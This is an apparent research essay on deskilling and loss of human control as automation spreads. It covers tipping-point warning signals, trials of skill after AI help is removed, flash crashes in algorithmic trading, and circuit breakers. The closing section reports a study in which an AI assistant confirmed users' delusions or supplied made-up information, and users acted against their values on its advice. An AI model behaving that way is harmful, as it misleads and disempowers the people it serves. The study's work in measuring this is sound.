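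Slower recovery has two effects that people can measure without knowing the equation. Each shock fades less before the next one arrives, so shocks add up and the variance of x rises. Each value of x also resembles the previous one more closely, because more of the last shock remains. This resemblance, called autocorrelation, is 0 if successive values are unrelated and approaches 1 if they are nearly the same. The table assumes very small random shocks of constant average size.

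| Pressure r | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Autocorrelation over one unit of time | Variance, compared with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 10.5 |

The threshold is at a pressure of about 0.385, and fluctuations increase by far the most just before it. Average reliance meanwhile rises only from −1 to −0.63. Fluctuations may therefore give a clearer warning than the average, if pressure rises slowly enough for people to measure them.

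Lei Dai and colleagues tested this with baker's yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse* (2012). Yeast cells break down table sugar outside their walls, and most of the product drifts away and feeds neighbouring cells. A dense population therefore grows well, while a sparse one may starve. Each day the researchers moved a small part of each population into fresh food. Diluting the yeast more heavily brought the populations closer to collapse. Near the threshold, fluctuations in population size became larger and lasted longer, as the theory predicts.

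In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested outdoors whether warning signals precede a tipping point. Over three years, they gradually added largemouth bass to a Michigan lake dominated by smaller, plankton-eating fish. The bass ate the smaller fish, which changed the rest of the food web. The researchers left a neighbouring lake alone so that they could separate the effects of the bass from those of the weather. Warning signals appeared in the first lake more than a year before the change was complete.

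A later experiment showed that people can act on such a warning. In *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017), Michael Pace and colleagues fertilised a lake until the signals suggested an algal bloom was coming. They then stopped adding nutrients, and the bloom subsided. This worked because they already knew the cause and could remove it.

### False alarms and missed transitions

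Critical slowing down does not prove that a threshold is near. The same signals appear in the version of the office equation that has no threshold, dx/dt = r − x − x³. If r rises from −2 to 0, the recovery rate falls from 4 to 1 and the variance roughly quadruples. That increase could be mistaken for a warning of a jump, which is impossible in this equation. Sonia Kéfi and colleagues make the point more generally in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (2013). The signals can also increase because the shocks have become larger or closer together.

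Researchers can produce false alarms by studying only systems that collapsed. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), simulated systems that could collapse purely by chance, with no threshold approaching. When they selected only the runs that ended in collapse, many showed apparent warning signals, because a series of unlucky shocks looks like slow recovery. Historical studies that start from known collapses may make the same mistake.

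Other transitions come without warning. A large shock can push a system out of its basin of attraction while its recovery rate is still normal. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen argue in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010) that such shocks explain the abrupt warmings during the last ice age, which came without a clear slowdown in recovery beforehand. A sudden change in the cause has a similar effect. If a manager raises r from 0 to 0.5 in one day, the office tips without spending time near the threshold.

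In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (2016), Sarah Burthe and colleagues looked for warning signs in 126 long-term records of lake and sea life, from plankton upwards. Only about one case in ten was a correct warning, and false alarms were more common than missed changes. The test was harsh because they counted any marked bend in the data as a change, while the theory applies only to certain kinds of threshold. But someone monitoring a real system usually doesn't know which kind of change is coming.

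Short records also make a rise in autocorrelation harder to detect. With 25 observations, an estimate of autocorrelation is typically off by about 0.2. An office that compared two sets of 25 observations could barely tell whether a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 was real or due to chance. At one measurement a year, that comparison would require 50 years of records.

Human groups pose a further problem because people's behavior may not show what they would do if others changed theirs. In Granovetter's model of a crowd with normally distributed riot thresholds, about six people riot when the spread of thresholds is just below a critical value, and nearly everyone riots when it is just above. In the norm experiment, most students kept choosing blue long after they had come to prefer green. The number choosing green might still provide a warning if brief departures from the norm took longer to die out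 as the group approached the tipping point. Andreoni and colleagues suggest using their game to test such signals.

### Institutions that people can redesign

The laboratory games lasted less than a couple of hours, and a student who had chosen blue for 30 rounds could choose green as easily as in the first. The games therefore test whether people can coordinate a return, but not whether they would still be able to do the work afterwards. For example, an accounting firm might poll its staff and find that everyone wants to stop using a program. The poll would solve the coordination problem, but the staff might no longer remember how to calculate depreciation.

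In other ways the games may make change look too hard. Participants were mostly anonymous and could not negotiate or sign contracts. Real organisations can compensate whoever goes first, give someone the authority to decide for everyone, or agree on a date to switch, as the southern railways did. But the groups that controlled their own penalties show that people who can change the rules may not use that power well.

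The yeast and lake experiments show that warning signals can occur in living systems when researchers know the cause, change it slowly and have a similar system for comparison. These conditions rarely all hold in an institution. It has no close match to compare it with, and its managers may change the software, the staff and the way they measure performance in the same year. People also react to forecasts. If a bank's customers hear that it is close to collapse, their withdrawals may cause the collapse. A warning about lost skills could lead managers to restore training and prevent the loss, which would make the warning look like a false alarm.

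Institutions have an advantage because the people in them can test recovery on purpose. An office could turn off its program for one day every three months and record how long the staff take to clear the backlog. If the time rises from one day to two and then to five, something is wrong, whether or not a threshold is near. This test is more direct than waiting for the variance of routine results to rise, and it would add to the measures RAND suggests, such as how often people override an AI system. It would also give the staff practice in working without the program.

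## Studies of skill after automated help is removed

Several research teams have taken automated help away and measured how well people work alone. Some studied people who already had a skill, and others studied people who were still acquiring one. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. The difference affects recovery, because an accountant who once understood depreciation can refresh that knowledge, while a recruit who never learned it has to start from the beginning.

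### Trials with students and programmers

The largest trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*). In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam on similar problems without help. Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had their books and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes from teachers, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

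The table adds the estimated effect of each program to the average score of the classes without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 percentage points, or 17%, below the other classes' average in the exam. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor had no measurable effect on exam results. The 2025 journal version, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gives the same main figures.

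The GPT Base students had probably copied the program's answers. When asked for one, it was correct only 51% of the time, and its reasoning errors lowered practice scores. If students had studied the faulty solutions, the errors would probably have lowered their scores on the matching exam problems too, but they had no clear effect there. These students did not think they had learned less than the others. As at the accounting firm, people could not see the loss in their everyday results.

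This trial measured how much students learned in a session and did not track their mathematical ability over the term. Its estimate pools all four sessions, so it does not show whether the gap grew. The trial also could not have revealed a threshold, because that would require several groups with different amounts of the same help.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among 52 programmers. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

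In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test than those who had not, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). This is 15% of the total points, though Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise what an AI writes. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

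Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
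| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions. Shen and Tamkin are probably right to expect a greater loss of learning with AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also far weaker than the systems of late 2026, and people have less reason to check the work of a tool that rarely fails.

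In a third trial, by contrast, students given access to AI did better on later tests taken without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and randomly chose which of them could use AI. All the students took a test without help immediately afterwards and another about a week later. The group with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3%, and 5.1 points higher on the second, about three-quarters of the initial advantage. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

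The results may differ because the AI took over different parts of the work. In the mathematics sessions, students needed to practise solving problems, but GPT Base solved them instead. In the essay trial, students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and they most often asked the AI for explanations. The tests covered the subject, so the AI had mostly taken over work that the tests did not measure. These students' unaided essays a week later were also somewhat better in style and relevance. But students who had mainly used AI to write for them lost their early gains in essay quality once they no longer had the AI.

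OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* also reports a gain. Students with access to ChatGPT's study mode, which is meant to guide them through a problem, scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than a group without AI. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, but it notes that most evaluations cover only a short period. A week is a long follow-up for these trials, whereas the accountants had used their program for seven years before losing it.

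### Doctors who sometimes work without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who regularly use such software get worse at finding adenomas without it.

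Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other measured differences.

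Nobody assigned these patients or periods at random, so the software may not be the cause. The review lists the season, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients as other possible causes. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. These totals also imply that 734 of the later colonoscopies used AI. If doctors tended to use it for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas.

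The data can't show whether the detection rate fell gradually or suddenly. The later period included about 216 unaided colonoscopies a month, and a detection rate from a sample that size has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, as large as the whole fall. Even with monthly figures, it would be hard to distinguish a steady decline from a drop in the first week.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen Norwegian doctors who each worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in total. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

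| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the software was removed differed significantly from its results before it was introduced. Six doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five found them more often, and two had hardly changed. Small lasting losses remain possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and their group had gained more than a year of practice by then, which could hide a loss.

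Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may be temporary, because they were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work. They cite a finding that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on. A habit of looking around less could plausibly carry over to the next patient and fade within weeks. But the Norwegian trial has no unaided colonoscopies from the middle phase, so it can't show whether the doctors lost skill and regained it or never lost it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it much.

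Other evidence is also inconclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection held steady after the software was introduced, though experience gained over that time could have offset a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but they compared only six people. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, reasonably calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent.

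### Pilots and drivers

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

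In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. A pilot who flies ten minutes of each flight by hand gets nearly seven hours of practice a month from 40 short flights, but only an hour from six long ones.

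The two findings are compatible if pilots keep enough control to fly safely but lose some precision. Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also fly different aircraft and may differ in other ways. The results are consistent with a gradual loss of skill, but equally consistent with a sudden loss once practice falls below some minimum.

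Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). Drivers who had used GPS more were worse at finding their way through a virtual environment without it. Three years later the researchers retested only 13 of them, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. Park and colleagues give the correlation as −0.68, but with 13 people the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to −0.9, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. With only two tests, three years apart, it is also impossible to tell whether the decline was gradual or sudden.

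### The figures behind a model

Park and colleagues derived the four rates of forgetting in their model from studies like these. They calculated each rate from one percentage and one length of time, assuming steady decay.

| Skill | Decline used for the model | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% over 4 sessions | Gap to other classes in exams held right after practice |
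| Colonoscopy | 21% over 12 weeks | Fall in the average between two three-month periods |
| Navigation | 30% over 36 months | Guess based on a correlation of −0.68 |
| Flying | 38% over 240 months | Share of pilots who failed certain tasks |

Only the colonoscopy figure is a measured decline, but 12 weeks is too long a period for calculating its rate. The later average includes patients seen throughout those weeks, when the doctors had used the software for about six weeks on average. Using six weeks would roughly double the rate of decline. Park and colleagues write that the decline appeared when the AI was removed, but the centres were still using it. Their formula also leaves out learning, although the doctors kept practising by doing 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI.

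The mathematics figure does not measure forgetting. Bastani and colleagues held an exam at the end of every session, so the gap did not need four sessions to build up. Nobody showed that the GPT Base students had lost anything they once knew. Park and colleagues also say that the GPT Tutor students "recovered fully" after partial practice, but those students were in separate classes, had never fallen significantly behind, and took no test of recovery.

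A correlation doesn't measure the size of a decline. If every driver's memory had declined half as much, the correlation between GPS use and memory decline would have been exactly the same.

The share of pilots who fail a task is a poor measure of how much skill they have lost. Suppose pilots average 80 points on a task with a standard deviation of 5, and the pass mark is 70. About 2% fail. If the average falls to 71.5, 38% fail, though the average score has dropped only 11%. For their 38% figure, Park and colleagues cite a different paper by Casner and Jonathan Schooler, *Thoughts in Flight*, which is about what pilots think about while they use automation. They also cite Haslbeck and Hoermann for the claim that pilots' motor skills were "well retained", although that study's subtitle says that automation erodes them.

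Park and colleagues conclude from the four rates that physical skills fade slowly and exam knowledge fades quickly. The mismatches leave little support for that comparison. Even if all four rates were accurate, they could not have confirmed the model's threshold, because a single decline fits a straight line, a curve or a sudden drop equally well.

To find a threshold, a study would need to assign several groups to delegate different shares of the same work and test each group without help every few weeks. The loss would be gradual if unaided skill fell a little more with each extra tenth of the work delegated, and threshold-like if, for example, skill held steady up to 60% and collapsed at 70%. The study would need to be large, since Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to detect a change of 5 percentage points.

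### Relearning and required practice

None of these studies measured how long people took to recover a lost skill after the automation was removed. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but it found no loss of skill. Older research on memory gives some reason for optimism. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he could relearn a list of syllables faster than he had first learned it, even when he could barely recall it. In 1984 Harry Bahrick tested people up to fifty years after they had studied Spanish at school and found that they forgot much of it in the first few years but kept the rest for decades.

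People who once learned a skill properly can relearn it faster than beginners can learn it. The programmers who let an AI write their Trio code have little of this advantage, because they learned little in the first place. A profession whose older members have forgotten a skill might therefore recover it much faster than one whose younger members never learned it, even if both do equally badly in an unaided test. Researchers can't tell these situations apart if they test people only once.

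Aviation has the best-known policy for preventing such losses. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued two safety alerts on manual flying, 13002 (in 2013) and 17007. Park and colleagues report that the alerts recommend more manual flying while the aircraft is cruising and the workload is low. Bastani and colleagues describe the first alert as advice to minimise autopilot use, which is a considerably stronger recommendation.

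Park and colleagues treat this guidance as a mandatory practice policy, like the one in their simulations, but it is a safety alert, which airlines can disregard. US regulations do require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A pilot can meet this requirement and still leave nearly all other flying to the autopilot.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that regular manual flying helps, since the pilots with the most recent practice flew most accurately. This evidence is indirect because nobody assigned the pilots different amounts of practice. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of practice also matters. Pilots who hold a steady course by hand during a quiet cruise practise controlling the aircraft, a skill the pilots in the study had mostly kept. This does much less for their ability to work out a position without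 a map display, unless they also turn off the map. Similarly, office staff who type figures into a spreadsheet once a month are working by hand, but they learn little about depreciation if the spreadsheet contains all the formulas.

### Whether people develop other skills instead

A common reply to worries about deskilling is that people put the time they save into something more valuable. Few accountants regret no longer adding long columns of figures in their heads. If people generally do use the time this way, a fall in one skill is a poor measure of what they can do overall.

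The essay trial offers some support, since students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading, and ended up knowing more. Contractor and Reyes also cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues showing that AI helped customer-support workers learn. But time saved does not always go into learning. The students with GPT Base did better in practice and learned less. The programmers with AI spent less time writing code, but some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, so the group did not save a significant amount of time. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on.

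People do not necessarily keep the abilities that AI gives them. Shen and Tamkin describe a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. In another study, people wrote better posts and emails with AI but did no better on later tasks without it.

Park and colleagues extended their model to two skills to examine the reply that people can use the time AI saves them to build other skills. When the AI could do only one of the two and people spent all the time they saved on the other, their total skill rose modestly. When the AI could do both, people lost both, however they divided their time. The result is not evidence about how people behave, but it shows that the reply depends on there being something worth learning that people will not also delegate, which was easier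 to assume when the machine was a calculator.

Gains in other skills may offset the loss of one, but a group that wants to take back a task needs the skill that task requires. A hospital whose doctors had become better at talking to patients and worse at spotting adenomas might be a better hospital on most days, but its doctors would miss more adenomas if the software failed. The Polish study counted only adenomas, so it could not have detected an improvement in how doctors talk to patients.

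## The automation of financial trading

In much of financial trading, even an expert can't look at the screen and decide for herself, as a doctor whose skills have slipped still can, because a price can collapse and recover before anyone has noticed. Exchanges also log every trade, often to the millisecond, so researchers can look for abrupt changes that office or hospital records would not show.

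### From the trading floor to algorithms

Exchanges took about three decades to automate. A timeline by the consultancy Brattle (2011) puts the first electronic trading systems in the 1980s. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched its electronic platform in 1992. Around 2000, people on exchange floors still handled most US share trades by hand. The New York Stock Exchange automated the publication of its price quotes in 2003.

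A person may still decide on an electronic trade and enter it with a click, but in algorithmic trading a program decides when to place orders and how large to make them. High-frequency trading is the fastest form of algorithmic trading. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms traded 92% of US share volume in 2019. Estimates for 2006 to 2018 put the high-frequency share between 26 and 61%, with a peak during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, though definitions vary.

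The best figures on automated trading come from the markets for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, Haynes and Roberts (2019) calculated how much of CME's trading volume came from automated systems. Both are economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets.

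| Futures on | Automated, Nov 2014 – Oct 2016 | Automated, Nov 2016 – Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Farm products | 48.5% | 55.5% |

Adoption was gradual and uneven. In dairy futures, people still placed about three-quarters of the volume by hand in the later period. Automation fell slightly in futures on the NASDAQ 100 share index, while total trading rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts.

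### Price jumps too fast for people

*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) nevertheless reports an abrupt change. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes a search of US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten steps in the same direction. The search found 18,520 such moves, or more than ten per trading day. In one, a share lost 14% of its price in 25 milliseconds.

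Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, a pattern in which doubling the size always makes an event rarer by the same factor. When they included shorter events, the pattern quickly broke down, at about 950 milliseconds for upward spikes and 650 for crashes. A chess grandmaster takes about as long as the crash threshold to see that her king is in checkmate. They conclude that people and machines set prices together on longer time scales, while machines alone set them on shorter ones.

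The reported break is between slow and fast events. It does not mark a date when machines took over, and adoption figures show no corresponding jump.

Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders follow strategies that react to the last m price moves, and there are 2^(m+1) strategies that really differ. Fast programs have to be simple, so m is small and many traders end up doing the same thing at once. The typical size σ of a price swing is then at least:

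σ = N/√(3 × 2^(m+1))

When there are more strategies than traders, it is roughly:

σ = √(N(1 − N/2^(m+1)))

With 100 traders, σ is at least 14 when m is 3 and about 9.5 when m is 9. Doubling the number of traders doubles σ when m is 3, where the market is crowded, but raises it by only a third when m is 9. The model fits the finding that very short events are much more common, but Johnson and colleagues assumed rather than observed that fast trading uses few strategies. Their data did not identify the traders, and they accept that other explanations are possible.

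Critics have offered two explanations for mini flash crashes. One is that a single large order can use up the best offers in the order book, the list of offers waiting on an exchange. Suppose buyers are waiting for 100 shares at $50, 100 at $49.80 and 100 at $49.50. Anyone who sells 300 shares at once pushes the price down by 1%, and a person can do that as easily as a machine. In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) found 5,529 such crashes in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. Goldman Sachs shares, whose order book had many gaps, had 124 crashes in 2008, while Apple shares, whose order book was full, had nine.

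The other explanation for mini flash crashes is regulation. American rules protect only the best price on each exchange from being bypassed. A trader using an "intermarket sweep order" can take the best price on every exchange, then fill the rest of the order on one of them, even if the others still have better prices. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes 68% of 5,140 crashes in four volatile months to these orders.

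Neither criticism establishes who was responsible, because programs can also send large orders and sweep orders, and probably sent many of these. Braun and colleagues also had data accurate only to the second, so they could not test for a change at 650 milliseconds.

Henrichs and colleagues had finer data, for 100 heavily traded shares in each of two years. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, when traders who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. In both years, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices tended to widen before an event began. They conclude that a shortage of waiting offers causes these events, whoever is trading. This is the most convincing account of the mechanism, but machines were trading in both years, so the comparison can't show how often an all-human market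 would have such events.

*Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance* (Turiel and Aste, 2022) reports a different threshold, in the number of shares that crash together. Small joint crashes mostly involve rarely traded shares, while large ones centre on the most heavily traded.

Whatever causes these events, they happen too fast for people to intervene. Those that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds on average. Many did little lasting harm. In about a quarter of the events in Braun and colleagues' data, prices had almost recovered after one further trade, but in about 30%, prices had regained less than a fifth of the loss even many trades later.

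### The crash of 6 May 2010

The most famous crash, on May 6, 2010, was slow enough for people to watch. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. Investors were already worried about Greece's finances, and by 2 p.m. the Dow Jones index of large American companies had fallen by about 1.5%, according to testimony by the SEC's chairman. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

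| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls rapidly. Other traders pass the pressure on to shares by buying E-minis and selling shares. |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' waiting orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level that morning. CME's software halts E-mini trading. |
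| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes after five seconds. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price, and most shares have recovered. |

The fund's staff had set the program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", so it sold more when others traded more. This positive feedback sustains itself only if each contract the program sells leads to more than 11 contracts of trading in total, since 9% of 11 is about 1. High-frequency traders raised the volume by rapidly passing contracts among themselves.

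These traders behaved as usual during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found the same relation between prices and the traders' holdings as on the previous three days. Together with slower market makers, who also buy and resell within the day, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The order was therefore too large for a market working normally, and the crash did not require any program to malfunction.

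The fund's part in the crash is still disputed. The data company Nanex argues that the program only posted offers for others to accept, though other researchers found that half its orders were for immediate sale. Nanex also notes that most of the program's sales came after the price had bottomed out, which fits the official figure of 35,000 contracts sold by 2:45. The program sold both while the price fell and while it rose, so the supply of buyers must have mattered at least as much as its selling.

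### How circuit breakers return a decision to people

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops or slows trading when prices move too far. CME's version is designed for chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a chain would move the E-mini futures price more than 6 index points, the software halts trading for five seconds. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

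A person can cancel an order in five seconds but can hardly find out what is wrong. Software also started and ended the pause, so people did not really take back the decision. The pause interrupted the feedback and let new buy orders accumulate. The E-mini began to recover immediately afterwards, though a single crash can't show how much the pause contributed. Individual shares, which the pause did not cover, kept falling after the E-mini began to recover.

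The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that gave people a larger role in trading. Golub and colleagues explain that when a share's price moved by a set amount, usually 1 to 5%, the exchange switched the share from automatic trading to a manual auction. Manual trading lasted between a fraction of a second and a minute or two, while the firm responsible for the share looked for buyers and sellers. But programs could still trade the share on other exchanges.

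Longer, market-wide halts avoid both problems. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, as it did four times in March 2020. The rule sets the trigger in advance, so people don't have to notice the danger within 650 milliseconds and only need to know what to do during the halt.

### What people lost and what they kept

People have lost most of their control over individual trades. Many still place orders by hand, but they can't supervise each trade made by a program that acts in milliseconds. The loss was gradual across the market, as programs took over a larger share of trading volume, but it is abrupt in any particular event because a person either has time to react or doesn't.

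People kept control over the design of each algorithm. The mutual fund's staff could have told their program to stop below a certain price. But the firms that design the programs don't control what they do together, and the firms keep their methods secret from one another. *How Complexity and Uncertainty Grew with Algorithmic Trading* reports that as algorithms spread through currency trading over a decade, the market became more predictable but also more complex and uncertain.

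Exchanges and governments still control the rules of the market. Exchanges cancelled some of the 6 May trades later that day, and regulators then limited how far a share price can move in a short time. An accountant who has forgotten the tax rules has no comparable way to recover. Control over the rules is slow, however. The crash lasted about half an hour, but the official report took nearly five months, and experts still disagree with it. After a similar event in the market for US government debt in October 2014, investigators found no clear single cause, according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*. Regulators may still have full power to change the rules, but if they can't tell what went wrong, they have to guess which change would help.

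### Whether trading could go back

A firm that returned to human trading alone would lose money. Suppose its trader offers to sell 1,000 shares at $50.02 and to buy 1,000 at $50.00, hoping to earn $20. News then makes the shares worth $50.10. A fast program buys them at the old price before the trader can withdraw the offer, and the firm loses $80. Kirilenko and colleagues found trading patterns consistent with fast programs exploiting outdated offers in the days before the 2010 Flash Crash.

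Traders who slowed down would be at a disadvantage only if others did not slow down too. Many exchanges already open with an auction. If an exchange held one every minute, a lead of a few milliseconds would be worth almost nothing. There are also still people who can trade by hand. From 2016 to 2018, they placed about a quarter of the volume in share-index futures and about 41% in farm-product futures.

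A return to manual trading therefore looks possible but costly, and the lock-in comes mainly from competition. None of these studies estimated the cost, which would include slower trading and perhaps business lost to foreign exchanges that kept their programs. The cost also probably rises with time, because running a manual market in thousands of shares takes more people, with different skills, than placing orders by hand in a market where machines supply the offers.

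AI that learns its own strategies could weaken the control that people kept over design. Investigators could read the fund's 9% rule and see what was wrong with it. Both they and the firm that owned the system would find it harder to do this with a strategy learned from data. Such AI could make crashes worse or reduce them. In Johnson and colleagues' model, swings grow when many traders share a few strategies, as they might if most firms relied on the same few AI models. But systems that draw on much more information than the last few price moves would increase the number of possible strategies, which in the model makes swings smaller.

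## Records of AI use and surveys about control

Some AI companies now have records of what people delegate to AI and when, almost as detailed as a financial exchange's records of trades. Several of the most detailed public analyses of such records come from Anthropic, which has its AI model Claude read conversations and sort them into categories so that its staff don't have to read them. Surveys show what people believe about their own control.

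### Conversations in which people defer to AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of Claude's consumer service in December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

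Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development. Some people had clearly acted on what the AI told them. In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it.

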